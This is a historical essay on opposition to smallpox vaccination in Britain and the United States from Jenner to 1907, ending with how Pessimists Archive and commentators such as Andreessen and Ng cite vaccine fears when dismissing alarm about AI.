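# Opposition to smallpox vaccination as a precedent for fears about AI

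## Smallpox, cowpox and the first fears of vaccination, 1798 to 1810

Edward Jenner, a country doctor in Gloucestershire, announced smallpox vaccination in 1798, and opposition to it began soon afterwards. People who think fears about artificial intelligence are exaggerated cite this opposition as a moral panic, a wave of public alarm out of proportion to the actual threat. ConnectSafely's *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics* cites alarm over the sewing machine in the same way. The vaccination example is usually illustrated with a London print of 1802 in which cows burst out of newly vaccinated people.

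### Smallpox and how people tried to avoid it

Smallpox had no effective treatment and killed between a sixth and a third of those who caught it. Lucas Pepys, in the *Report of the Royal College of Physicians of London, on Vaccination* (1807), gave the lower figure, and Erica X. Eisen, in *The Mark of the Beast* (2021), gives the higher. In London it caused nearly a tenth of all deaths, and more in some years. Survivors could go blind or lose the use of a limb, and most had pitted scars on their faces. The historian Matthew Newsome Kerr, whom Eisen quotes, thinks that a quarter to a half of the British population had visible marks from the disease before 1800.

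People could protect themselves from smallpox by catching it on purpose. In variolation, which the eighteenth century called inoculation, an operator took matter from a smallpox sore and put it under the skin of a healthy person, who would with luck have a mild case and then be immune. The usual estimate is that 1 to 3 percent of patients died. Claire Litt's essay on the 1802 print cites a figure of 1.4 percent, which Benjamin Franklin published in the 1750s. Later operators reported fewer deaths. The College of Physicians estimated one in 300 where whole towns had the operation, while a practitioner in Jamaica, whose letter John Ring printed in *Dr. Friese, on Vaccination* (1807), had lost one in 150 of about three thousand patients. Variolation also endangered other people, because the patient had real smallpox and could pass it on. The College concluded that the practice, however good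 for the individual, had kept the contagion going and increased deaths from naturally caught smallpox.

Country people had long believed that anyone who caught cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, from milking could not catch smallpox. In 1796 Jenner tested this belief. He took fluid from a sore on the hand of a milkmaid, Sarah Nelmes, and put it into the arm of James Phipps, his gardener's son. Phipps fell slightly ill and recovered. Jenner then gave him fresh matter from a smallpox pustule, and no infection followed. *Lectures on the More Important Diseases of the Thoracic and Abdominal Viscera* dates this second procedure to 1 July. It was variolation, which parents at the time paid for, though doing this to a child would shock a modern reader.

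The Royal Society returned Jenner's paper with friendly advice not to publish it, for the sake of his reputation, and he published it himself two years later. Other doctors then repeated his test on a large scale. *Rise and Growth of Vaccination Law* reports that by 1801 Jenner could count more than 6,000 people inoculated with cowpox, most of whom had since been inoculated with smallpox as well, without effect. Vaccinators did not need a cow for each patient, because they could take lymph, the fluid from a vaccination blister, from one person and put it straight into the next. This was called arm-to-arm vaccination. Nobody could explain why vaccination worked, since the medicine of the day held that smallpox travelled in bad air.

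### What the opponents objected to

The loudest objection was disgust at putting animal matter into people. Its chief spokesman, Benjamin Moseley, physician to the Royal Hospital at Chelsea, included a long attack on cowpox in a 1799 treatise on sugar. Sandra Carpenter's *The cow-pock,-or-The wonderful effects of the new inoculation!* (2021) quotes him deploring the introduction of a "bestial humour into the human frame". He wondered what strange mutations might follow, and mentioned Pasiphaë, the queen in Greek myth who mated with a bull and gave birth to the Minotaur.

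Within a few years, opponents of vaccination were reporting these mutations in particular people. William Rowley, physician to the St Marylebone Infirmary, published a book in 1805 with coloured plates of an "ox-faced boy", with half his face swollen out of shape, and a small girl covered in sores, whom he called the Mange Girl. The second edition added Ann Davis, an old woman with horns. Moseley went to see the boy at Rowley's request and remarked that the face seemed to be turning into a cow's. Moseley himself wrote about Sarah Burley, whose face had begun to resemble an ox's, and Edward Gee, who had grown patches of cow's hair. Another pamphleteer, Halket, conceded that the horns might be far-fetched, but insisted that vaccinated children became stupid and grew "mental horns".

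In the December 1805 *Book Reviews* section of the *Medical and Physical Journal*, a reviewer reported that the ox-faced boy had an ordinary abscess. It had burst, his face had returned to its natural shape, and a surgeon at the Bloomsbury Dispensary was looking after him while it healed.

Rowley also argued on religious grounds that God sent smallpox, whereas cowpox was the work of "presumptuous man". The clergy did not generally support him. Rowland Hill, a popular London preacher who had already written a treatise in favour of vaccination, suggested in his letter *Rev. Mr. Rowland Hill, on Vaccination* (1807) that if Moseley were locked in his room until he could write with modesty, he would stay there for life. The physicians of Edinburgh reported a simpler objection among ordinary parents, who thought it wrong, perhaps criminal, to have any part in giving their child a disease. That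 worry is easy to recognise, and it did not depend on believing that vaccination could make people grow horns.

The medical objection that most deserved attention was that vaccination did not always work. In *Mr. Leese, on Vaccination*, L. Leese complained that a pamphlet by a Mr Goldson had, by 1804, helped to persuade a respected London physician. John Birch, surgeon to St Thomas's Hospital and to the Prince of Wales, continued to call vaccination an "experiment" and used the word in the title of *A Copy of the Answer to the Queries* (1807). In *Mr. Ring, on Vaccination* (1807), Ring had to discuss a failure in one of his own patients, a Miss Dawes, who developed smallpox pustules seven years after he vaccinated her. She had been sleeping beside her brother, who was recovering from variolation. Ring answered with cases in which variolation had also failed, one of them fatal, and showed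 that doctors had made the same complaint against variolation when it was new.

He was right about that, but the opponents also had some valid concerns. Jenner's supporters expected protection to last for life, and it often did not. The science writer Thomas Levenson acknowledged this to MIT News in *The long history of vaccine hesitancy* (2026), and said that some of the early fears were reasonable. In an 1804 letter that Carpenter describes, Jenner admitted that a contaminated needle had given some patients smallpox along with their cowpox. Parents also had reason to worry about catching other diseases from material taken from another child's arm, since that child might not have been examined first.

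Moseley and Rowley also had a financial reason to oppose vaccination, since both had practised variolation and vaccination threatened to end that trade. Rowley's title page ended by advertising his own "certain, experienced, and successful" method of variolating, at which the reviewer of 1805 exclaimed, "Aye, there is the business." The Irish College of Physicians wrote that variolation in Dublin had belonged to one branch of the profession, whose interests were strongly opposed to vaccination. The people making these accusations were mostly vaccinators, and Parliament had voted Jenner £10,000 in 1802, so neither camp was disinterested. Rowley's motive helps explain why he saw a resemblance to an ox in an abscess, but it does not settle whether vaccination sometimes failed.

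### Gillray's print

James Gillray (1756–1815) made his living from satirical prints, many of them about politicians and the royal family. His publisher, Hannah Humphrey, issued his print *The Cow-Pock, or, the Wonderful Effects of the New Inoculation!* on 12 June 1802, nine days after a newspaper reported Jenner's award.

The Morgan Library & Museum's catalogue entry, *The cow-pock, or, The wonderful effects of the new inoculation!*, gives the fullest description of the scene, which is set in a crowded room in a vaccine institution. A frightened young woman sits in an armchair in the centre while a doctor holds her right arm and gashes it with a knife. Beside him, a ragged, misshapen boy holds up a bucket of "Vaccine Pock hot from ye Cow". He wears a St Pancras charity badge on his sleeve, and a pamphlet on the benefits of vaccination sticks out of his pocket. On the left, poor patients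 push in through a doorway, and a haughty assistant ladles "Opening Mixture", a laxative, into their mouths.

The people already vaccinated are on the right. A pregnant woman has one cow coming out of her mouth and another dropping from under her petticoat. A man dressed as a butcher despairs at the horns on his forehead. A labourer with a pitchfork watches a cow break out of a swelling on his arm while another comes through his breeches. Around them, more cows struggle out of a nose, an ear and a cheek. A picture on the wall shows a crowd worshipping the golden calf.

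Many captions present the cartoon as an attack on vaccination. UC Santa Cruz Library's *Cowpox Cartoon* says it "condemns the vaccine", the LIFE Photo Collection says Gillray was opposing Jenner's technique, and Why Evolution Is True, in *The original anti vax poster* (2019), calls it the first cartoon of its kind. Writers who have studied the print more closely mostly disagree. Godfrey Pearlson, in *Smallpox vaccination in the satirical work of James Gillray* (2017), reads it as ridicule of the rumours that opponents were spreading. Carpenter agrees but thinks Gillray also captured the real revulsion that people felt. Litt thinks he was mocking both sides, with the golden calf standing for the vaccinators' blind faith and for the fortune to be made. *The Cow-Pock, or the Wonderful Effects of the New Inoculation!*, a commentary on a website about Gillray, points out that supporters and opponents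 could both buy prints, which gives a commercial reason to doubt that he took a side at all.

Gillray's print seems to mock both the vaccinators and their opponents. Under the title he wrote "Vide the Publications of ye Anti-Vaccine Society" (*vide* is Latin for "see"). He was attributing the cows to other people's pamphlets, which suggests that he did not believe in them himself. But the vacant-looking doctor and the calf on the wall mock the vaccinators.

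The society was almost certainly part of the joke. Carpenter advises treating it sceptically, because organised anti-vaccination societies appeared only after Parliament made vaccination compulsory. Wolfe and Sharp's *Anti-vaccinationists past and present* (2002) dates the first league to 1853. But in a letter of August 1806 that Ring published, Dr Friese, who directed vaccination in Silesia, mentioned the president of a "London Antivaccinarian Society", and Ring wrote of "Anti-vaccine Societies" in March 1807. Both men were partisans and may have used the name mockingly. Even if some club did exist by 1806, that was four years after Gillray's print.

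Most catalogues identify the doctor as Jenner, the obvious target because of his £10,000 award. The website commentary makes a decent case that he is William Woodville, who ran the smallpox hospital at St Pancras and had become one of Jenner's loudest supporters. Surviving portraits show Woodville with the high forehead and white hair of Gillray's figure, whereas Jenner's hair was sandy. The nose looks more like Jenner's, so Gillray may have blended the two, though the doctor's identity matters little here.

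Gillray was a professional humorist, and *The Cow-Pock* exaggerates other people's fear, so it is misleading to present the print as a sincere expression of fear. It is good evidence that talk of bovine side effects was common enough in 1802 for London print-buyers to get the joke, and that some of them already found it funny, but it cannot show how many people believed the talk. Gillray could work from Moseley's hints about mutations, and perhaps some gossip, but not from the most notorious cases, such as Rowley's ox-faced boy, which came three years after the print.

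The print titled *Vaccination* is sincerely hostile, and it better illustrates what opponents wanted the public to fear. Indiana University Libraries reproduce it with the British Museum's catalogue text. Horned doctors tip baskets of babies into the jaws of a cow-like monster covered in sores, while Moseley, Rowley, Birch, Robert Squirrell and George Lipscomb march to the rescue with swords marked "Truth". An obelisk bears the five men's names. Cataloguers date the print to 1802, but Wolfe and Sharp reprint a text of 1807 that describes the same monster and obelisk, so the print may well be some years later.

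### The medical bodies respond

Official opinion favoured Jenner early on. A House of Commons committee backed his claims in 1802, and in 1806 the Commons asked the King to have the Royal College of Physicians investigate the progress of vaccination and what was hindering it. The College wrote to its licentiates and sister colleges, advertised for evidence, and questioned the opponents in person. Its report, which Pepys signed as president on 10 April 1807, strongly recommended vaccination. The College found that the opponents had no experience of vaccination and relied on hearsay. It attributed the reports of monstrous new diseases to "the inventions of designing, or the mistakes of ignorant men".

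The best numbers came from the Royal College of Surgeons, which sent a questionnaire to every member it could find in the United Kingdom. The 426 who replied had vaccinated 164,381 people. They reported 56 cases of smallpox afterwards, 66 of skin eruptions and 24 of inflamed arms, three of them fatal. At the College of Physicians' rate of one death in 300, variolating the same number would have killed about 550. The surgeons were reporting on their own work and would have missed patients who moved away and caught smallpox, so the true count of failures was surely higher. Still, the reported figures would have to be far too low for vaccination to have been as deadly as variolation.

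The physicians went too far in dismissing the idea that protection might wear off. They admitted that vaccination was only eight years old, but argued that people who caught cowpox from milking had been known for long enough to show that their immunity, at least, lasted. This was a reasonable argument, but the evidence came from milkers, and protection did not always last in people who had been vaccinated.

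The College of Physicians also thought the scare mattered less than its later fame suggests. It wrote that alarming prints and pamphlets had shaken confidence, "particularly of the lower classes", and members of the College of Surgeons listed hostile publications among the reasons why vaccination was declining in London even as it grew in most counties. But the physicians thought indifference and expense had done far more harm. People sought protection when an epidemic frightened them and forgot about it afterwards. If the physicians were right, "moral panic" overstates the opposition of these years, which came from a few energetic pamphleteers, while most of the public was indifferent.

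The College recommended free vaccination for the poor and cautiously suggested that the legislature might stop those who still preferred variolation from "doing mischief to their neighbours". It looked forward to a time when all opposition would cease. Parliament banned variolation in 1840 and in 1853 compelled parents to vaccinate their infants. Opponents then formed a real anti-vaccination society.

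## Compulsory vaccination and its opponents in Britain, 1853 to 1907

Parents who distrusted vaccination could decline it while it was voluntary. From 1853, parents in England and Wales who did so were breaking the law, and by the 1880s thousands of people were facing summonses for it. The opposition grew much larger than any Moseley and Rowley had raised, and its arguments were better.

### How the law tightened and then gave way

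The Act of 1840 made vaccination free but optional. Poor Law guardians, the local boards that ran poor relief, had to provide it at the ratepayers' expense. In 1853 Parliament made vaccination compulsory for every healthy infant within three months of birth, or four months for orphans. Parents who did not comply faced a £1 fine. *Rise and Growth of Vaccination Law* lists earlier compulsory laws in Bavaria (1807), Denmark (1810) and Sweden (1814).

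The 1853 law was weak because nobody had the job of enforcing it. In 1861 guardians gained the power to appoint a prosecutor, but then a parent named Stafford, who had already paid one fine, argued that magistrates could not punish him twice for the same offence. The Court of Queen's Bench agreed, which meant that a parent could pay a pound once and be permanently exempt.

Parliament closed that gap in 1867. Magistrates could fine a parent the same £1 repeatedly until the child was vaccinated or turned fourteen, and could imprison those who did not pay. John Simon, the government's chief medical officer, found the repeated penalties unpalatable, according to a biographer cited in *The Politics of Prevention* (Porter and Porter, 1988). In 1871 Parliament required every board of guardians to appoint a vaccination officer, whose duties included prosecuting parents.

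A flat fine hurt a labourer far more than a solicitor, especially when it was repeated. Many working-class communities believed that the authorities were singling them out (Regional Historian, 2021), and trade unions often joined the campaign as part of a wider struggle against the upper classes. Some middle- and upper-class people also objected, but they could more easily afford the fines.

The stricter law worked for a few years. Newsom Kerr (2025) reports in *An ‘arsenal for the supply of ammunition for the defence of vaccination’* that fewer than 5 percent of infants in England and Wales missed vaccination in 1873. By the end of the century, about a third missed it.

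Parliament gave way in 1898, ending the repeated penalties and exempting parents who, within four months of the birth, satisfied two magistrates (or one paid magistrate) that they had a conscientious objection. This brought the phrase "conscientious objector" into English law, well before it was applied to military service. Many magistrates refused to accept parents' objections, and in 1906 only about 40,000 parents obtained exemptions.

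From 1907 a parent needed only to sign a declaration to exempt a child from vaccination, which cost between a shilling and eighteen pence. A medical journal attacked the bill in an article titled *The Surreptitious Abolition of Compulsory Vaccination* (1907). The title fairly describes the bill's effect, although some compulsion formally survived until 1946. The Liberals had won a landslide in 1906. Gatherer, Deignan and Sanderson (2023) think anger over vaccination contributed to the win, and cite Arnold Lupton, an anti-vaccination campaigner who won Sleaford on a 12 percent swing. They also mention food prices, taxes and welfare, so vaccination was one election issue among several.

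### When the leagues began

Popular accounts tend to present the opposition as organised from the start. Medway Council's *The Anti-Vaccination Movement* describes an Anti-Vaccination League arising from the 1853 Act, and Wolfe and Sharp place its founding in London that year. Neither cites a document from the 1850s as evidence. There were riots in Ipswich, Henley and some other towns, and one determined pamphleteer, John Gibbs, who ran a water-cure establishment and published *Our Medical Liberties* in 1854. Times Higher Education's *Sceptics who needled doctors into making sure shots* describes the pamphlet as a 64-page defence of the freedom to refuse vaccination, and dates the organised movement to after 1867.

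The earliest documented league is the Anti-Compulsory Vaccination League, which John's cousin Richard Butler Gibbs founded in Finsbury, London. Porter and Porter date it to 1867, as a reaction to that year's Act. It must be slightly older, because George S. Gibbs's *Vaccination* (1866), a protest to a minister about an unsuccessful bill of that year, is marked "Printed for the Anti-Compulsory Vaccination League". So 1866 is the best-supported date. The idea of an 1853 league may come from confusing the year of the law with the founding year of the league that opposed it.

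By 1871 Gibbs's league had 103 branches and claimed 10,000 members. Porter and Porter warn that nobody had fully documented the movement's size outside its own records, so the membership figure deserves some caution. Beck, in *Issues in the Anti-Vaccination Movement in England*, dates the organised repeal movement to after 1871, which is too late for the first league but about right for a national campaign.

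After Gibbs died in 1871, the leadership changed hands. William Hume-Rothery, a clergyman, and his wife Mary founded a National Anti-Compulsory Vaccination League at Cheltenham in 1874. William Tebb set up a London society in 1880 to lobby Parliament. In 1896 he merged it with the provincial groups to form the National Anti-Vaccination League, whose name no longer included the word "compulsory".

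### Opposing the vaccine and opposing compulsion

People could object to compulsory vaccination without objecting to the vaccine. George Canning, a future prime minister, told Parliament in 1808 that he believed vaccination was a safe protection against smallpox but would oppose any attempt to compel it. The Marylebone Anti-Compulsory Vaccination League, founded in 1869, sold memberships for a shilling. Its two stated objects were to repeal the compulsory clause and to help defend members whom the authorities prosecuted.

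Most of the leading campaigners held both views. Hume-Rothery called vaccination a "physical curse", but also argued that even if it were the greatest blessing in existence, the state would have no duty to enforce it. F. W. Newman, a retired professor of Latin, wrote that Parliament had "no right of assault" against a healthy body. The philosopher Herbert Spencer used vaccination as an example of the folly of enlarging the state. Their supporters included many homoeopaths, spiritualists and believers in natural healing, and a much larger number of parents whom magistrates had fined.

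Lyon Playfair, the MP who led the defence of the law, replied that Parliament already limited personal liberty wherever people could not protect themselves. He did not think disbelief in a proven remedy entitled a man to an exemption that would harm society, and he called the death of an unvaccinated child "omissional infanticide". The parent's choice exposed the child to smallpox, and the child might infect the neighbours.

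To qualify under the conscience clause of 1898, according to Porter and Porter, parents had to show that they genuinely disbelieved in vaccination and objected to putting infectious matter into their child's blood. Someone like Canning, who trusted the vaccine but disliked the compulsion, would have failed this test.

### Keighley and Leicester

Opponents could also get elected as guardians and then refuse to prosecute anyone. The guardians of Keighley in Yorkshire did this, and several went to prison in 1876 rather than enforce the law. The Hume-Rotherys had been recommending martyrdom as a tactic.

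Leicester resisted on a larger scale. Smallpox killed 314 people there in the epidemic of 1871–72, although the town's medical officer said that vaccination had been "sedulously attended to". *Leicester and the Anti-Vaccination Movement 1853-1889* (Ross, 1967) traces the town's hostility to that experience. Prosecutions rose from 2 in 1869 to 1,154 in 1881. Between 1869 and 1884 the courts sent parents to prison 61 times, in most cases because the parents chose not to pay a fine. The share of children successfully vaccinated fell from 84 percent of those born in 1873 to 36 percent ten years later.

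On 23 March 1885, when some 5,000 people were under summons, the Leicester Anti-Vaccination League held a demonstration to which more than fifty towns sent delegates. Newsom Kerr puts the crowd at 80,000 or more, and Wolfe and Sharp put it at up to 100,000. The marchers carried banners to the market place and hanged Jenner in effigy. *The Times* attributed the town's opposition partly to its recent freedom from smallpox and partly to a widespread belief that vaccination had caused disease and death. At the next election, opponents of compulsion won a majority on the board of guardians.

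### Was the vaccine dangerous?

The belief that *The Times* reported had some basis. The gravest charge against vaccination was true: it could give a child syphilis. In arm-to-arm vaccination, an infected infant who looked healthy might pass the disease to children vaccinated from its blister. In 1871 Jonathan Hutchinson, a surgeon and one of Simon's inspectors, described two sets of such cases to a House of Commons select committee. The committee still concluded that there was nothing to fear, provided that vaccinators took proper precautions with the lymph and checked the patient's health. This was a lot to require, since Simon had found "flagrant evidences of unskilfulness" throughout the public system when he took over its supervision in 1858.

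It is hard to know how often this happened. Hutchinson's cases prove that the danger was real, but two clusters are too few to show how common it was. Richard Gibbs spoke of "hundreds of cases" of vaccine poisoning at his free hospital in London, but he had a strong motive to overcount.

Opponents also blamed vaccination for erysipelas, a spreading bacterial infection of the skin. This is plausible, since any cut can let bacteria in and a dirty lancet makes infection more likely. In the Royal College of Surgeons' early survey, deaths from infected arms in general came to roughly one in 55,000 vaccinations, though the rate may well have been higher at crowded public stations.

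Other deaths probably had nothing to do with vaccination. Charles Washington Nye, a watchmaker in Chatham, began campaigning against vaccination after two of his children were vaccinated and then died. Medway Council notes that he blamed the vaccine despite a record of cholera. So many Victorian infants died that some were bound to die soon after being vaccinated, and grieving parents had no good way to tell whether the vaccine was the cause.

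Growing the lymph on calves, which do not carry syphilis, avoided the risk of passing on the disease through vaccination. Charles Cameron, a Glasgow MP, led a campaign in Parliament for the change, but calf lymph became standard practice only in the 1890s, some twenty years after Hutchinson's evidence. During those years the state compelled parents to accept a method with a known and avoidable danger, which seems to be one of their strongest complaints. The anti-vaccinationist press, however, ridiculed the campaigners for calf lymph because it opposed vaccination of any kind.

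Opponents were also right that protection faded. The select committee of 1871 described vaccination as "a very great protection" against catching smallpox and an almost absolute one against dying of it, a more modest claim than the lifelong immunity Jenner's supporters had expected. Denmark made revaccination compulsory in 1871, but British law concentrated on infants, so many adults had only the protection that remained from a single childhood dose. William White, first editor of the movement's journal, the *Vaccination Inquirer*, wrongly took the need for a second dose as proof that the first was useless. Edgar Crookshank, a professor of bacteriology and one of the most eminent critics of vaccination, admitted that it protected many people for a time, according to *Progress in Medicine*.

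### Wallace's statistics

Alfred Russel Wallace, who conceived of natural selection independently of Darwin, was the most famous scientist among the anti-vaccinationists. He gave evidence to the Royal Commission and published *Vaccination a Delusion* in 1898. He based his case on death rates for whole populations over many years. He argued that smallpox had begun to decline before vaccination could have been responsible, and had kept declining alongside other diseases that spread in dirty, crowded towns and had no vaccine. He also cited the epidemic of 1871–72, which struck after eighteen years of compulsion, and the example of Leicester, which had since largely stopped vaccinating infants and, he argued, had not suffered for it. He accused the authorities of inflating the number of smallpox deaths before Jenner.

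Wallace was right that a falling death rate does not show what made it fall, but the same objection applies to his own use of the figures. Drains, housing, isolation hospitals and vaccination were all changing in the same decades, and national totals cannot separate their effects. The epidemic of 1871–72 counts against the belief that one infant dose protected for life, but it is much easier to explain if protection fades.

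A better test is to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people who caught smallpox in the same outbreak. *Progress in Medicine* gives the figures for an epidemic in Leicester itself, where 1 of 178 vaccinated patients died (0.6 percent), against 19 of 153 unvaccinated (12 percent). It also summarises 5,000 cases that a Dr Welch treated in Philadelphia, where 16 percent of the vaccinated patients died and 58 percent of the unvaccinated.

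White objected that a fair comparison of this kind would have to match "class with class, physique with physique, age with age". He had a point, since poor and sickly infants may have been likelier to miss vaccination and likelier to die anyway. Opponents also accused doctors of falsifying the records of the dead. Even honest doctors could record a vaccinated patient as unvaccinated if a severe rash hid the scar. These biases could account for part of the gap, but they would have to be very large to produce a twentyfold difference. Among Welch's vaccinated patients, about 11 percent of those with good scars died and about 27 percent of those with poor ones, as one would expect if vaccination worked and a botched vaccination worked less well.

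Some of the movement's other statistical arguments were much weaker than Wallace's. A Mr Wheeler told the Royal Commission that people saved from smallpox would die of measles, scarlet fever or similar diseases instead. The editor of *The Lancet* mocked this argument, replying that vaccination was apparently acceptable only if it made people immortal.

### Isolation in Leicester, epidemic in Gloucester

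Wallace was correct that Leicester had stopped vaccinating most infants and had escaped disaster. From 1877 the town's health officials relied on finding cases quickly, and only six people died in that year's outbreak. A local Act of 1879 required householders and doctors to report smallpox at once or face a penalty of up to £10. Officials then took the patient to hospital, quarantined the patient's contacts, watched them for a fortnight, and disinfected or burned clothes and bedding.

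But Leicester's method also used vaccination. Glover wrote in *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester* (1894) that the town's first line of defence was "a cordon of revaccinated persons" around every case. Leicester's medical officers had told him that they revaccinated themselves, the sanitary inspectors, the nurses and the other people in the patient's house. Leicester is therefore good evidence that a well-run town could manage without vaccinating every baby, but not that it could manage without any vaccination.

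Gloucester neglected both. Its guardians stopped prosecuting parents in 1887, and within a decade nearly 85 percent of the city's children were unvaccinated. When smallpox spread early in 1896, the National Anti-Vaccination League put up posters advising people to avoid the isolation hospital and nurse the sick at home, nearly the opposite of what Leicester did. About 2,000 of the city's 42,000 people caught the disease, and 434 died. *An Object Lesson for Antivaccinists*, a medical editorial published that June, reported that the death rate was highest among the unvaccinated and that unvaccinated survivors had usually suffered most.

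In April the guardians resumed enforcement, and volunteers went from door to door and carried out nearly 35,000 vaccinations and revaccinations in two months. Francis Bond, the doctor who led the work, credited vaccination with ending the epidemic. He was probably right, though epidemics also end when too few people are left to infect. At the next election, anti-vaccinationists won every contested seat on the city council and the board of guardians. By the 1920s more than 80 percent of Gloucester's infants were again unvaccinated. Newsom Kerr takes this as a sign that doctors who concentrated on attacking the League had missed the real reasons parents avoided vaccination.

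### The Royal Commission and the end of smallpox

After pressure from Leicester, the government appointed a Royal Commission in 1889 to hear the opponents' grievances and the case for vaccination. J. T. Biggs, secretary of the Leicester league, prepared the evidence of more than forty witnesses. In 1896 the majority concluded that vaccination protected against smallpox. They wanted to keep it compulsory but drop the repeated penalties, and they recommended calf lymph and revaccination. They thought isolating patients was useful but doubted that it could replace vaccination, since a bad epidemic might fill the hospitals faster than a town could build them. Two members, the physician W. J. Collins and the Leicester MP J. A. Picton, signed a minority report that rejected compulsion.

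The opponents therefore won most of the political argument despite losing most of the medical one. Porter and Porter add that vaccination had by then made smallpox rare enough for Parliament to relax the law without much alarm.

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Its campaign combined mass vaccination with finding cases and vaccinating the people around them, a strategy that had similarities to the one used by Leicester's health officers.

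| What opponents feared or claimed | How it turned out |
|---|---|
| Vaccinated people would come to resemble cattle | False |
| Vaccination gave no protection, and sanitation alone would end smallpox | False, though isolation did help |
| Other diseases would kill the children whom vaccination saved | False |
| Arm-to-arm vaccination could spread syphilis | True, until calf lymph replaced it |
| An infected arm could kill a child | True, but apparently rare |
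| Protection would not last for life | Often true, and the reason for revaccination |
| Repeated fines were unjust to the poor | Political, though they plainly hit the poor hardest |
| Parents should decide, and the state has no right to compel an operation on a healthy child | Political: Canning accepted the vaccine and still agreed |

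## How vaccine fears entered the argument about AI, 2017 to 2026

Vaccination entered the argument about AI through Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper reports about people fearing things that later became ordinary, such as bicycles, radio and the Walkman. The collection includes a page on opposition to vaccines. Louis Anslow, the writer and technologist who runs it, thinks much of the alarm about AI is the same kind of fear, and several well-known people who agree with him recommend the collection.

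### What Pessimists Archive does

The site sorts its cuttings by subject and gives the newspaper, date and page for each. Readers can send in finds. A newsletter and a podcast tell some of the stories at greater length. Anslow's author page at Freethink, an online magazine, describes the project as a way to jog "our collective memories" about the hysteria that new technologies and trends often meet.

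On its "About" page, Pessimists Archive calls looking back at old fears the "best antidote to fear of the new". The project says it hopes for more rational debate about emerging technologies, without moral panic or "incumbent protectionism", which presumably means established businesses encouraging fear of a rival. Its sponsors support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress", so it campaigns for a cause as well as keeping records.

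Pessimists Archive's entries on vaccines include *Anti-Vaccination Riot*, from an 1881 issue of the illustrated weekly *The Graphic*, and a page of the *Indianapolis Star* from December 1904. The archive introduces both with the claim that opponents' arguments "have stayed the same over the centuries". The science writer Thomas Levenson, who granted that some early fears were reasonable, makes a similar case in his book *A Pox on Fools*. Ars Technica's review of the book, *Grifters, cynics, and true believers* (2026), says the arguments now widespread online are as old as vaccines.

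This is roughly true of the disgust, the distrust of doctors and the appeals to God. But the complaint about syphilis became weaker once calf lymph was in use, and the objection to repeated fines could arise in Britain only after Parliament imposed them. The same introduction also claims that people who had fought the older and more dangerous "inoculation" (variolation) did not welcome vaccination as a safer alternative. The reverse is true of the best-known British opponents of vaccination, Moseley and Rowley, who were variolators themselves.

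Pessimists Archive's newsletter *AN ABSURD PREJUDICE* (2021) is named after a *New York Times* article of 1875. The *Times* writer was surprised that prejudice against vaccination had survived nearly a century of practice, blamed "dense stupidity", and predicted that the prejudice would decline as knowledge spread more evenly. The newsletter says the article describes the anti-vaxxers of 2021 "perfectly", and that the prediction failed because "human psychology repeats". But an article mocking the opponents of 1875 is a poor guide to what they thought. Hutchinson had reported his syphilis cases only four years earlier, and parents who had heard of them were not stupid to fear vaccination.

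### The podcast episode

Jason Feifer, editor-in-chief of *Entrepreneur* magazine, presented the podcast's episode on vaccination. The episode probably dates from 2017, since he mentions measles in Minnesota and an anti-vaccine march in Washington as recent news. He covers Jenner and the British leagues briefly and spends most of his time on two men in Massachusetts.

Immanuel Pfeiffer was a Boston doctor who fasted for publicity and advertised that he could cure chronic diseases by laying on hands. Smallpox broke out in the city in May 1901. That November the chairman of the board of health, tired of the anti-vaccinationists, invited their leaders to prove their sincerity by exposing themselves to the disease unvaccinated. Pfeiffer accepted in January 1902 and toured the smallpox hospital on an island near the city. He caught smallpox and took a cab home to the town of Bedford. The driver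 learned from a newspaper who his passenger was and went to a hospital to have himself and his family vaccinated. On 9 February the *New York Times* ran a headline saying that Pfeiffer would probably die. A month later the paper reported that he was recovering, "with his views on the disease unchanged".

Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran pastor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, refused vaccination in 1902 because, he said, a vaccine had harmed one of his children. He also refused to pay the $5 fine, and his appeal reached the United States Supreme Court as *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*. Jacobson argued that his liberty included the right to keep a vaccine out of his body. The court ruled against him, seven to two, in 1905. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a community in great danger could restrict individual liberty through reasonable regulations, but he made an exception for people whom the vaccine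 would harm. Lyon Playfair had defended compulsion in the British Parliament on similar grounds.

Feifer concludes that people trust their own experience over any amount of expert evidence. Pfeiffer had survived smallpox, and Jacobson thought he had seen a vaccine harm his child. Nye, the Chatham watchmaker who lost two children, had reasoned the same way.

The episode gives a fairer account of the opponents than the website does. Feifer says that people who feared variolation had "legitimate reason for concern", given how many patients it killed. His guest George Annas, a professor of health law at Boston University, says that vaccines in the early 1900s were far inferior to today's and that some people no doubt had bad reactions that their vaccinators had not explained well. Feifer still thinks opposition to vaccines "fits really neatly among every other fear" on the programme, because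 it keeps coming back. He does not discuss fears about AI. His closest reference is a joke that medicine in 1900 worked, "but not really", like Apple's voice assistant, Siri.

### From old newspapers to AI

Anslow turned to AI in earnest in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March he published a history of predictions that robots were about to take all the jobs, and on 3 June an article in the Pessimists Archive newsletter about the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom he called "the original AI doomer". ("Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.)

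Three days later Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) and linked to the Wiener article. He wrote that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, and that the history collected by Pessimists Archive makes this pattern "vividly clear". He admitted that many new technologies had led to bad outcomes, and that a moral panic does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about". But he argued that panic inflates a concern that may be legitimate until serious problems become harder to deal with.

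Besides the historical comparison, Andreessen argued that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". He complained that people who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis. He also questioned his opponents' motives, as Jenner's supporters had questioned Rowley's. He divided supporters of regulation into sincere believers and opportunists who would profit from rules that kept out competitors.

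The essay brought the archive new readers. *We're not all going to die*, a guest essay in Daily Maverick, recommended the "nifty" collection of warnings about typewriters, radio and cars as amusing in hindsight. Its writer had been feeling gloomy about AI and found Andreessen refreshing. In November 2023 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, praised the site on Twitter for documenting alarm over many beneficial innovations. He wondered whether statements about AI causing human extinction would join the collection once the current alarm "dies down", which he assumed it would. Pessimists Archive displays his post among its endorsements, beside Andreessen's remark and one from the psychologist Steven Pinker.

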